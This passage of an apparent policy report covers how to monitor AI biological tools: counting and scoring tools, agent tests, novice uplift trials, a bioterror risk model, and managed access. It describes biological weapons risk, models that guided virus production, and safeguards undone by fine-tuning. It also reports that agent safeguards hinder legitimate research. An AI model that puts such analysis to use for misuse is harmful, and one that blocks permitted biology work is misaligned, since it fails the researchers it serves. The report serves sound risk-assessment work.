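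Banerjee and Raju chose all of these numbers to show how the calculation works. They say they have not validated CENTRY experimentally on large AI systems or standard tests. They prove many mathematical guarantees, but each depends on assumptions that a user would have to check. One assumption is that different sources of risk leave distinguishable traces in the system's behaviour. They also point out that a surprising reply may be harmless, so surprise alone does not measure danger.

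CENTRY requires a continuous record of what a system does and a way to change its settings. A company that hosts an agent might have both, and could try CENTRY when the agent runs biological tools. For a tool that people have downloaded, outside monitors have neither.

CENTRY adds new cases to its training records as provisional, and counts them as established examples only after later evidence supports both the risk and its supposed cause. This rule would transfer easily to a system that reads papers, which could otherwise learn from its own guesses. An LLM judge that sees a tool's previous score could make the same mistake by treating that score as further evidence that the tool is dangerous.

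## How can capability trends and the spread of tools be measured?

Even with an up-to-date score for every tool, officials would want to know how the whole field is changing. A claim that biological AI is "growing fast" can mean that developers are releasing more tools, that the best tools are getting better, or that more people can use existing tools.

The number of tools, their best performance, and the number of people who can use them can change independently. If fifty laboratories fine-tune the same protein model for fifty different enzymes, there are fifty more tools, but the best performance may not have improved. If a drug company trains a much better model and keeps it in-house, the best performance rises, but hardly anyone gains access. If someone builds a simple website for a five-year-old tool, thousands more people may be able to use it without any new tool or better performance.

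| Trend | A possible measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tools | New tools found each year by the same search | A better search finds more tools even if developers release no more than before |
| Best performance | Highest score on a fixed test | Scores stop rising when the test becomes too easy, and a new test starts a new scale |
| People able to use tools | Share of tools that are open, and how often a non-specialist can complete a harmless task with one | Openness shows who could get a tool, and task tests cover only a few tools |

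### Correcting a count for a better search

Suppose a monitoring team records 100 new tools in its first year and 180 in its second, an apparent rise of 80%. Between the two years, however, the team improved its search, and audits suggest that recall went up from 50% to 75%. The correction is a simple division:

Estimated number of tools = recorded tools ÷ recall

That gives 100 ÷ 0.5 = 200 tools in the first year and 180 ÷ 0.75 = 240 in the second, so the real rise was 20%. With the old search, the team would have recorded 120 tools in the second year, so 20 of the 80 extra tools on its list reflect growth and the other 60 reflect the better search.

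The correction depends on accurate recall estimates. If each estimate could be wrong by five percentage points in either direction, the real growth could be anything from 1% to 41%. It is safer to run the improved search on the first year's papers as well. It would find about 150 of the 200 tools, and the rise from 150 to 180 is again 20%. This method doesn't require knowing the recall, as long as it is the same for both years. Recall may be slightly lower for the second year because some recent papers will not have been indexed yet.

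Epoch AI's first database listed 368 models, and its second, less than a year later, listed 1,196. The two totals don't show how much the number of models grew, because Epoch AI changed both the categories and the search between the two databases.

Zakaria reports that all eight categories in the Global Risk Index are growing rapidly. This is better evidence because it comes from sorting the results of one search by release date. It could still exaggerate the growth if a search using today's vocabulary finds today's tools more easily than those from 2019.

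Even a perfect count gives a major advance and a minor variation the same weight. Epoch instructs the language model to enter each official version of a model separately, so a group that releases one tool in three sizes adds three entries. A monitoring team could count families of tools as well as versions, which would show whether growth came from new tools or from variations on existing ones.

### What can the best systems do?

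The strongest recent performance results come from language models. Liu and colleagues tested agents on three tasks that required both biology and programming, and every agent outscored the median expert on all three. The agents did best when they could rely on published knowledge and well-documented protocols, and worse on a task that required new reasoning about biological data. Outscoring the median expert means beating at least half of the experts, but not necessarily the best one.

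More results appear in the *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), a spring review of AI in biology by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 30% of the problems that a panel of experts had failed to solve in BioMysteryBench, a bioinformatics test that Anthropic itself published. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 outscored its predecessor on one test of bioinformatics and one of genetic data analysis. GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI built for biology, beat the general-purpose GPT-5.4 on six of the 11 tasks in the LABBench2 test. OpenAI was then releasing a new GPT-5 model about every six weeks, so these results are probably already out of date.

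Biological tools seem to be improving more gradually. The experts NTI consulted described the period as one of refinement. A new version of one open-source protein design tool, released in December 2025, runs about ten times as fast as the old version and does work that used to require several separate models. These gains might not show up in an accuracy test, even though a laboratory benefits from being able to try ten times as many designs in a day.

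Large general-purpose biological models still perform poorly on cases that differ much from their training data. In a comparison published in November 2025, general-purpose DNA models were worse than specialised ones at predicting gene expression (how active a gene is), though fine-tuning might close the gap. A team that tracked only the biggest models would therefore miss the best performance on some tasks. It would need a separate test for each kind of task, and it could not sensibly average a protein design score with a gene expression score into one trend for "biology".

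Any such test eventually saturates, meaning the best systems get nearly everything right. A rise from 96% to 98% may then reflect as large an advance in capability as an earlier rise from 60% to 90%, because scores cannot exceed 100%. The answer key may also contain errors, in which case even a flawless model would score below 100%.

Test developers usually respond to saturation by writing a harder test, which breaks the trend in a different way. If the best model scores 95% on the old test and 40% on the new one, a chart joining the two scores would falsely show a drop in ability. Running several older models on the new test too shows roughly how the two scales correspond. For example, models that scored 60%, 80% and 95% on the old test might score 5%, 15% and 40% on the new one.

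A score can also rise because of the software around a model. *AI for Biologists* (2026), a review of large biological models and the agents that use them, reports that an agent with a specially packaged version of a genome model outperformed general agents. A monitoring team should keep the packaging the same across tests to track progress in the models themselves, and test the best packaging available at the time to track what users can do. It could publish both figures, clearly labelled.

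### Can agents operate biological tools?

RAND's June 2026 study of agents is relevant to both performance and diffusion, because an agent that can run a tool may let people without the usual training use it. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested agents based on seven language models, four closed and three with open weights, all released between February and April 2026.

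The team wrote 61 questions to test whether the agents could choose a suitable tool. Of these, 32 described only a function, such as generating protein structures, and 29 described a scenario with a particular biological goal. The team asked each question once with a list of 53 tools to choose from and once without it, and repeated everything three times.

On the questions about function, six of the seven models scored above 80% with the list, and all seven did slightly worse without it. Random guessing from 53 options would score about 2% on a question with one right answer. On the scenario questions, many scores fell to between 30% and 70%. Some of the drop came from refusals and filters, but models that answered nearly everything also did worse. Lee and colleagues caution that the scenarios were different questions, not the same ones with context added, so the drop doesn't show that context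 itself lowers scores.

The team then asked the agents to operate two tools, one that predicts properties of pathogens and one that designs proteins. Each tool came with two target proteins, and each model had ten attempts at every version of the task. The tasks were deliberately basic. The agent had to use the prediction tool to reproduce calculations from a published paper, and the design tool to produce one result that passed some simple checks. Nobody made the designs in a laboratory or assessed whether they would work.

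Many of the agents that attempted the tasks could complete them, but few did so every time. When they failed, they had usually understood how the software was organised but made a single mistake. Giving them more biological detail did not reliably help, and on one of the protein design tasks it seemed to make them worse. Ten attempts is also a small sample, so an agent that succeeded in all ten could still have a true failure rate of up to about 26%, using a 95% confidence limit.

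Open-weight models did about as well as closed ones on the harmless protein design task. The team warns against concluding that they are equally capable, because the task was too easy to reveal a gap. Saturated tests have the same ceiling problem.

Refusals also make it harder to measure trends from such results. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, two closed models that the researchers expected to be among the most capable, mostly refused the tasks involving viral proteins or were blocked by filters. If a later version refused less often, its success rate would rise even if it were no more skilled. Monitoring teams should therefore report refusals separately from failures.

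The study leaves out some of the difficulties that a real user would face, since the researchers had already downloaded and installed both tools. No one corrected the agents' mistakes, which Lee's team thinks makes the results an underestimate. The team did not test people on the same tasks, so the study can't show how much better a novice would do with an agent than without one.

Agents show some signs of progress since earlier tests. Lee's team cites OpenAI results in which a specially trained version of GPT-4o completed a task with a protein structure tool 10% of the time, while the other models, including o1, never did. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* introduced a fuller test of agents using protein design tools in 2025. Agents have very probably improved since then, but the rate of improvement can't be calculated from these studies because they set different tasks.

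As GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues, an agent that operates biological tools could help both novices and experts. This complicates an older view of the risks, in which chatbots would help novices and biological tools would help experts.

Standard connectors may make it easier for agents to use tools. *AI for Biologists* compares the Model Context Protocol, released in late 2024, to a USB port for AI. Once somebody has packaged a tool to fit the protocol, any compatible agent can use it. A volunteer could therefore make an existing tool available to many agents in an afternoon, and a search for new tools would miss the change. A monitoring team could record which tools have such connectors and, every six months, test the leading agents on the same set of harmless tasks using those tools. Trials with human volunteers, such as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance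 on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), measure people's abilities more directly but take much longer to run.

### How open are the tools, and what do people build from them?

Diffusion also depends on whether people can get the tools. In Epoch's database, about 58% of models have open inference code, which is the code needed to run them, but only about 23% have open weights. Depending on which of these counts as "open", a report could claim that most biological models are open or that fewer than a quarter are. Someone with the code but not the weights would have to train the model first. A skilled group could sometimes do this, because about 46% of models share their training data and most models are fairly small, but a novice probably could not. The share of models with open weights or a public website is therefore a better indicator of how many people can use a tool straight away.

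The 23% may be too low. Epoch took this information from papers, so it could have missed weights that developers posted months after publication. A program that checked the tools' download pages every month would catch many of these late releases.

Another possible measure is how long an open equivalent of a leading tool takes to appear. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* describes one case, in which an open-source competitor to AlphaFold 3 came out six months after the original. If the typical delay fell from a year to three months, restricting access to the original would delay the spread of its capabilities much less. One case can't establish a typical delay, and someone would have to judge whether each competitor was equivalent.

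Derived models are a more reliable sign of spread. Epoch found that developers had fine-tuned 253 of the 1,196 models (21%) from existing ones, and that 58 of these came from a single family of protein language models. The database links base models and derived models in both directions, so if experts raised a base model's score, they could look up the derived models that might need reassessment. The figure of 253 is a minimum, since many people fine-tune models for their own use and never publish them.

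Safeguards have spread much less. Epoch AI found documented safeguards in 3.2% of models, or about 38. More than half of these were frontier language models, and the rate among models outside that group was only 1.4%. Epoch did not assess whether the safeguards work. Only 2.5% of models had a formal risk assessment before release.

These figures don't reliably show a trend. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* cites an earlier survey that found safeguards in 3% of 375 tools, close to Epoch's 3.2%. But Epoch's total includes frontier language models, 95% of which have safeguards. If the earlier survey left such models out, the fairer comparison is with Epoch's 1.4% for the other tools, which would suggest a fall. The surveys may also have defined safeguards differently. Reporting language models and biological tools separately would at least keep a change in the mix of tools from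 being mistaken for a change in developers' behaviour.

### Where do the tools come from?

According to Zakaria, the 1,131 tools in the search for the Global Risk Index came from 76 countries, and the 57 finalists came from 24. Even if no small group of countries dominated advanced work, a list of 57 tools would probably cover far fewer countries than a list of 1,131, because most countries with only one or two tools would drop out. RAND could test for concentration by repeatedly drawing 57 tools at random from the full list and counting the countries in each draw. If the draws usually covered about 24, the advanced tools would be no more concentrated than the rest.

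Epoch's data show clearer signs of concentration. The United States and China together account for most of the models, with the United Kingdom, Canada, Germany and Switzerland well behind. Epoch had information about the organisations behind only 865 models (72%), and 249 of those involved organisations from more than one country. It also records where an organisation has its headquarters, so a model that a Californian company built entirely in London would count as American.

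All these figures describe developers. They can help a government decide whom to talk to about safeguards, but they don't show where the users are. People in all 76 countries could download open tools even if every developer of those tools worked in one city.

### Do downloads, stars and citations measure use?

Epoch uses GitHub stars and citations to help identify notable models, and both are easy to collect but are imperfect measures of use. A star takes one click, and the person who gives it may never run the code. Researchers often cite a tool only to say that their own is better. Citations also take months to appear, and someone who uses a tool without publishing a paper will never cite it.

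Downloads are closer to actual use, but they are easy to misread. If a tool's monthly downloads rise from 2,000 to 12,000, 10,000 new people may have found it, or one laboratory may have set up a server that downloads a fresh copy before every test. Agents could inflate the counts further if they download a tool each time somebody asks a question. The counts can also be too low, because a lecturer may download a tool once and share it with a class of eighty, and people who use it through a website download nothing.

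Older tools also tend to have higher totals on all three measures because they have been available longer. The monthly increase is a better guide to current interest. A sudden rise is a reasonable trigger for reassessing a tool, as long as nobody reports it as a rise in users.

Derived models are stronger evidence of use, since fine-tuning a model requires getting it to run. One could also count the separate institutions, excluding the developers' own, that report using a tool in the methods sections of their papers. A language model could probably extract this fairly reliably. The count would still miss companies, hobbyists and anyone with a reason to hide their use.

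### What do interviews notice that counts miss?

NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scans*, which NTI aims to publish every six months, rely much more on people. For each scan, NTI reviews papers, preprints, model evaluations and company announcements, consults about 10 to 20 experts from universities, industry and policy, and asks a working group to comment on the draft. It invites new experts each time but also asks earlier ones to return, to give the scans some continuity.

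Interviews for the spring 2026 scan suggested that safeguards on coding agents often hinder legitimate biological research. A count of open tools could therefore overstate access, because some researchers who depend on agents to run the tools may be unable to use them. Some experts had also noticed a pause in efforts to connect language models to outside biological tools, possibly because Anthropic and OpenAI had become more cautious. A database of releases would not record connections that companies decided not to build.

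The scan also describes a shift towards private data and closed models. Some companies credit their latest gains partly to data they do not share, and some keep their newest models for their own use. If this continues, the number of published tools and the best public test scores could level off while the most advanced private systems keep improving, and anyone relying only on these public measures might wrongly conclude that progress had slowed.

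Interviews can also reveal changes before they affect the counts. According to NTI, some American laboratories that have lost funding are continuing existing work but cannot start new projects. If so, those laboratories may produce fewer tools a year or two later. The experts also said that scientists currently use language models more as thinking partners than as independent researchers, for example to summarise literature or suggest a better experiment. This might affect the pace of research considerably without producing any new tool.

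Twenty experts is a small sample, and a different twenty might have noticed other things. The scans also don't produce a number that anyone could track across editions. NTI published the first scan (winter) in March 2026, and interviews for the second (spring) ended at the beginning of April, so the second scan's finding of "steady, incremental progress" since the first covers a very short time.

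A monitoring team could use expert interviews to decide what to count next. For example, one of NTI's interviewees had noticed a growing number of companies offering biological design through websites, where customers can use a model without obtaining its weights. A team could list those services now and count them again in six months. It could also ask experts about puzzling numbers. If the count of new protein design tools suddenly halved, people in the field might know whether developers had stopped building them, stopped publishing them, or started describing them in terms that the search didn't cover.

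## Do scores based on publications reflect real misuse risk?

The scores, counts and trends in a monitoring system come mostly from published papers. To conclude from a paper that a tool poses a misuse risk, an assessor has to infer that the tool works as described, that it would help a particular kind of person, and that this help would make harm more likely or more severe. The table applies these inferences to Courier, the fictional gene therapy tool.

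| Inference | What must be true of Courier | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| From published claim to working capability | Its suggestions really do get more of the treatment into muscle | Other groups run it and test its suggestions in a laboratory |
| From capability to uplift | Some kind of user achieves more with Courier than without it | A trial that compares similar people with and without the tool |
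| From uplift to harm | More people could and would do harm, or could do worse harm | Estimates of how many people would try, what else would stop them and how bad the result would be |

Uplift is how much better people perform a task with an AI tool than with the resources they would otherwise have. It depends on the person, so Courier might save an experienced virologist a month but do nothing for a novice who couldn't test its suggestions.

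A score based on publications covers only part of the first inference, because a claim that is accurate for one task may not hold for a related one. For example, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which drug-discovery software worked less well with AlphaFold's predicted protein shapes than with shapes from experiments.

### Should assessors read about tools or test them?

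The Centre for Long-Term Resilience prefers to start by reading about a tool rather than testing it. In *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, Smith, Rose and colleagues explain that biological tools do such different jobs that a test for one is often useless for another. For example, a test of whether a protein design tool can produce toxins would not work on software that assembles genomes.

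A government could test only the riskiest tools, but it would first have to know which ones they are. Smith's team, like Halstead, doubts that training computation would identify them. Experts also don't know which stage of the risk chain holds attackers back most. Reading papers and consulting experts costs less than testing tools, so assessors can cover many kinds of tool.

Testing can also be dangerous, as Halstead warned, and Smith's team adds that even a written test could show people how to carry out one stage of making a weapon. The team would therefore consider testing only if the literature and expert opinion aren't enough to reach a decision about a high-risk category. Experts would first test a tool by hand, then turn any worrying findings into automated tests for later tools.

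The case for testing is that a paper can overstate a tool's abilities or omit some. A developer may report results only on data that suit the tool, and assessors who rely on the paper will then score the tool too high. A developer may also never have tested for an ability. If Courier's developers measured only how well their designs reach muscle, readers of their paper would have to guess how well the designs reach other organs.

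Harmless substitute tasks avoid some of the danger. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) recommends that laboratory trials use a task that stays safe even when a novice gets it wrong but still resembles what an attacker would need to do. These aims conflict somewhat, because a safer task usually resembles the dangerous one less.

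As with the Global Risk Index, a monitoring team could use scores based on publications to choose which tools to test. It could also label each score "claimed", "reproduced" or "tested with users" to show officials what kind of evidence supports it.

### What have trials of uplift found?

Three recent studies measured uplift by comparing novices who had AI and the internet with novices who had only the internet. In the largest, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 people at Active Site, a non-profit in Massachusetts. Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 people biology problems to solve on a computer.

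| Study | Language models | Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, o3, GPT-4.5 and others; GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 from August 2025 | Core laboratory sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | ChatGPT o1 | Getting bacteria to make a precursor of insulin | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and others | Eight sets of biology problems | Over 17% correct | About 5% correct |

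All three studies tested language models, so they provide no direct evidence about specialised biological tools. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial of such a tool.

Hong's participants worked without a teacher or a written protocol in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had to work out each procedure and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main question was whether they could grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a modified virus of a type used in gene therapy. The language models ran without their safety classifiers, so these could not have hindered the AI group.

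So few people finished that the comparison is weak. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% in the internet group and 40.4% in the AI group. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have somewhat reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

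Some results suggested that AI helped. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, but these results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step in a task must have passed the earlier ones.

The Los Alamos task had the opposite problem, because it was so easy that it didn't separate the groups well. Three of the five people with AI finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped people who got stuck. While designing the study, the team tried a version of ChatGPT that could use video and audio, but its instructions were often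 to press a red button that the equipment didn't have.

Zhang's team found a much larger effect. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds alternated between working with and without AI, while 47 people with scientific and programming backgrounds each worked under one condition. Participants had up to 13 hours for some problems. Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it, or roughly three and a half times. The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. On three of the four problem sets that experts had also attempted, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet.

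The language models often did better alone than when novices used them. AI gave no advantage on a long virology problem for which every participant received the key research paper. Zhang's team suspects that having the paper meant participants had to read rather than search for information. If so, much of the uplift on other problems may have come from finding the right information.

Hong and Zhang tested several of the same models, but the uplift was large on computer tasks and uncertain in laboratory work. Although the tasks and participants also differed, a high score on a computer test is weak evidence that a novice could do the laboratory work.

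Bad advice from the models was part of the problem. Joe Torres, a senior author of the laboratory trial, said that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. SecureBio and RAND later analysed the participants' chats and found frequent errors in the models' advice, according to a notice in Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows hand movements better than text.

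Participants may also have got less out of the models than they could have. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such studies, warns that people may not realise they can show a chatbot a photo of their experiment. It suggests training both groups to use AI, so that the training can't explain a difference between them. Hong's team gave both groups four hours of training. To estimate the worst case, a study would need more skilled users, and possibly special access to models without safeguards.

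All the models in these trials are now more than a year old, and no laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to be public. Participants in Hong's trial spent about 22,600 hours in the laboratory in total, so a monitoring team could not run a similar trial for each of several hundred tools.

### Do current models already raise the risk?

Peppin and colleagues reviewed the research in 2024 and concluded that the evidence did not support popular fears about AI and biological harm. They compared four early studies of language models. One had no internet-only group, and two others, with 45 and 100 participants, found no statistically significant uplift. In the fourth, Anthropic reported "minor uplift" without giving full details. The reviewers cited scarce data, unreliable predictions and the continued need for laboratory skill as limits on biological tools. They considered harm a future risk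 rather than an immediate one, and said that dismissing it would be irresponsible.

*AI-Enabled Biological Design and the Risks of Synthetic Biology* (2026), a post from the University of Virginia, summarises a 2025 report from the US National Academies. The report found that biological tools could already design single molecules, possibly including toxins, but could not adequately model how a pathogen spreads or causes disease. It concluded that no available tool could design a working new virus from scratch, because the necessary data did not exist. Anyone with a design would still have to build and test it.

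In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that the danger already exists. They think safety assessments give too much weight to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people usually learn by doing. They cite, for example, a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. They also talked with three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and judged that all three gave accurate guidance for producing a known virus from synthetic DNA.

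The RAND paper is evidence about what the models can explain, but it doesn't measure uplift because no novice followed the instructions. In Hong's trial, novices with newer models mostly failed at simpler work, which makes it harder to believe that good written guidance is enough. But the trial also weakens the argument from tacit knowledge, because more than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, a task the researchers expected to be hard without a mentor. And if wrong advice held people back as much as poor technique did, better models could remove part of the barrier.

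Parts of the more sceptical assessments are also out of date. After Zhang's study, it is hard to maintain that language models add little to what people can do with the internet alone on computer-based biology tasks. Peppin's other main point, that information is only one part of the chain leading to harm, still holds.

The National Academies' statement about new viruses also needs revising. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports an August announcement by Stanford University and the Arc Institute that AI had helped design complete, working genomes. Sixteen of the designs became viruses that infected and killed bacteria. These viruses do not infect people, and the result doesn't show that a tool can design one that would spread through a human population. The Academies' narrower conclusion, about agents that could cause an epidemic, may therefore still hold. But an assessor who relied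 on the broader statement about new viruses would now score some tools too low.

### How much would uplift change the harm?

The final inference is the hardest to check because there are no known cases to test it against. Peppin's team knew of no biological tool that anyone had misused to cause real harm. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own.

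Some sceptics argue that help with a few steps changes little when every step must succeed. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, gives the example of seven steps, each with a 50% chance of success, for an overall chance of about 0.8%. But if AI raised the chance for three of those steps to 90%, the overall chance would be about 4.6%, nearly six times as high. One person would still probably fail, but the increase could matter if enough people tried.

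Not everyone who could use biology to cause harm would try. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes the researcher David Manheim as saying that "most people don't want to do terrorism". The few who do rarely have the skills and resources for a biological attack.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a GovAI report, combines these questions in a model with six inputs. It covers attacks by one to five people, acting without a state or terrorist organisation, who try to start an epidemic. The model multiplies the inputs to estimate expected deaths per year:

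Expected deaths = A × L × O × R × E × D

| Input | Meaning | Righetti's rating of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A: actors | People with the relevant education and enough money | High |
| L: laboratory success | Share who could make a known virus if nobody interfered | Low |
| O: operational success | Share of those who would also succeed in real conditions | Medium |
| R: radicalisation | Share who would try in a given year | Low |
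| E: escalation | Chance that a release kills at least 10,000 people | Low |
| D: damages | Expected deaths if it does | High |

Righetti estimates the first four inputs separately for biology PhDs with laboratory training, for science and engineering graduates, and for everyone else. Without further help from AI, he puts the chance of such an epidemic at 0.15% a year, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%. He then imagines AI that enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus in the laboratory and also helps them plan an attack. Without added safeguards, the chance would rise to about 1% a year and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000.

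Hong's trial gives some indication of whether AI had reached that level by mid-2025. The AI group's success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower than the internet group's, and a standard 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly 10 points lower to 7 points higher. This is modest evidence against a 10-point gain from those models. It doesn't rule one out for newer models, or for better-trained users, since most participants were undergraduates.

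Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed Righetti's report and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the annual chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. This is close to his result, but they had seen his reasoning, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm it.

Most of the uncertainty in the estimate without added AI help comes from two inputs, how often biology PhDs become radicalised and the small chance of an exceptionally deadly epidemic. Righetti's central guess for radicalisation is 0.3 per million people each year, with a range of 0.03 to 3. His range for deaths is 100,000 to 10 million, even though he gives the evidence a high rating, because a few extreme epidemics have a large effect on the average.

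By a rough calculation, PhDs account for most of the estimated risk. Of the roughly 150,000 PhDs with enough money, 20% could make a known virus and 67% of those would succeed in practice, which leaves about 20,000 people. (One table labels the 67% as the share who would be stopped, but Righetti's totals fit much better if it is the share who would succeed.) At 0.3 attempts per million people a year, the chance of an attack by this group is about 0.6% a year. The same calculation gives about 0.2% for science graduates and less than 0.1% for everyone else.

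In the scenario with AI help, science graduates would account for more than 60% of the attacks, so their radicalisation rate would probably matter most. Righetti also doubles that rate in this scenario, because some of the experts he interviewed thought that people are more likely to attempt an attack when they expect it to work. Part of the projected rise therefore comes from an assumption about motives, which no test of an AI system could confirm.

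Better capability scores would do little to narrow the two widest ranges, but they could still help estimate how much AI multiplies the risk. Righetti uses the same figure for deaths per epidemic with and without AI help, so an error in that figure doesn't change the ratio between the two risks. AI help would make an epidemic about seven times as likely by his own estimates, and about six times as likely by the reviewers' medians. Anyone weighing the cost of a safeguard against the lives it might save would still need the absolute numbers.

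Specialised biological tools matter in the model mainly because they might help someone find a dangerous virus, which would raise E. When Righetti adds this to the scenario, expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 50,000 a year, with a range from 3,000 to 984,000. He rates the evidence for E as low and leaves some details out of the report because they are sensitive. Scores for biological tools would therefore inform one of the inputs that outsiders are least able to check.

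## How can policymakers act on scores and alerts?

When a tool moves from Amber to Red, the right response from an official depends on how good the evidence is, how quickly things are changing and whether the developer still controls the tool. The table below lists four proposed kinds of output, each for a different decision. No government appears to use such a scheme.

| Output | Decision it could inform | Evidence it needs | Time to act |
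|---|---|---|---|
| Trend report | Which research to fund | Repeated counts and test results | Months |
| Flag on one tool | Whether to test the tool more closely | A high score based on publications | Weeks |
| Urgent alert | Whether to contact the developer | Confirmation by experts, and a release the developer can still change | Days |
| Finding of wide diffusion | Whether to strengthen later defences, such as DNA synthesis screening | Open copies, derived models and signs of use | Months or years |

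A trend report can be useful even if it contains some errors. If it shows that the number of protein design tools has doubled while hardly any have safeguards, a funder might pay for research on safeguards, and would probably do so even if the count were off by 10%. A mistaken urgent alert does more damage, because an official might call a university group about a harmless model, and the group might be less helpful the next time.

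### Why can't a government recall released weights?

Model weights are harder to recall than cars once people have downloaded them. A car recall works because the manufacturer knows who bought the cars and the owners want them repaired. Someone who downloads a model's weights has a complete copy that runs without any connection to the developer, and the developer may not know who has it. Deleting the original web page stops new downloads from it, but existing copies still work.

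Carter and Butchello (2026) point out in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* that even if a model's weights are not released, a skilled user with the code, the training data and enough computing power can train an equivalent model.

Safeguards that developers build in before release may not last either. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, describes an open genome model whose developers had left some virus data out of its training. Other researchers fine-tuned the model on the missing data, and its predictions about viruses improved significantly.

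Officials can still act on an alert about a tool with open weights. They could ask the developer to hold back a more capable version, or ask experts to check models derived from the tool. They could also ask hosting sites to remove the files, which might slow the spread, though a public request would draw attention to the tool. Eight of the 13 Red tools in the Global Risk Index were open, so officials would often face this situation.

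Alerts are therefore most useful before release. Researchers sometimes describe a model in a preprint and promise to post the weights later. A monitoring system could look for such promises and send those papers to experts first.

### Using a score to decide who gets access

Carter and Butchello's framework, written for NTI, sorts tools into four risk levels and matches each level to the people who should have access. Users can either get the full model or use an API to send requests to a copy on the developer's server.

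| Risk level | Full model | Through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1: very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2: low | Identified, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3: medium | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identified, legitimate users |
| 4: high | The same, with a specific project that needs it | The same, with a reason to use the tool |

For the lightest check, a developer might confirm a user's email address and affiliation. If access requires a reason to use the tool, the user might also have to show identification and some link to the scientific community. If it requires a specific project, the user might have to provide grant documents. API access gets lighter checks because the developer can watch for unusual requests and keep safeguards in place.

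Courier, the invented gene therapy tool, closely resembles one of Carter and Butchello's examples of a medium-risk tool. Under their framework, Courier's developers would have let registered users run it through an API and given the full model only to researchers who needed it. Now that the weights are public, the framework can guide only the release of the next version.

A government that used scores this way should use only the capability score. The Index's composite rating also reflects availability, so a capable tool could get a lower rating because its developer restricts access. Someone might then take the lower rating as a reason to remove the restrictions.

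Rivera (2025), in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, doubts that managed access suits current tools. He argues that security experts haven't defined the threats clearly enough for developers to know which tools to restrict or whom to admit. He also thinks the academic groups that build many of these tools couldn't afford to run such a system. Carter and Butchello want funders to offer developers cheap or free computing if they manage access properly, which would address the cost but not settle which tools belong at which level. In early 2026, Yassif wrote for NTI that the organization still had to establish a clearly defined set of risk tiers.

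### How much risk is too much?

Several experts interviewed for NTI's spring 2026 scan objected that the field has produced many evaluations without first agreeing on risk tolerances or red lines. A risk tolerance is the amount of risk a society will accept in return for a technology's benefits, and a red line is a limit it won't allow anyone to cross. These experts argued that nobody can turn evaluation results into policy without either.

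Suppose Courier's capability score rises from 3 to 4. One official thinks faster progress on muscle disease justifies the extra risk, and another wants the developers to withdraw the tool. They may agree on the score, but they disagree about how much risk to accept, so a more accurate score wouldn't settle their argument.

The objection is strongest for decisions to restrict a tool. If an agency can test five tools this year, a ranking is enough to show which five look most worrying. But to tell a developer not to release a tool, the agency needs a reason why that level of risk is too high. Ideally, it should settle on that reason before it knows whose tool is involved.

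Setting a tolerance for harm itself would be very difficult. If a government accepted at most a 0.2% annual chance of a deliberate epidemic, nobody could tell whether the country was within that limit, because Righetti's estimate of the chance without further help from AI already ranges from 0.02% to 1.4%. A limit on what a tool can do is easier to check.

### If this happens, then do that

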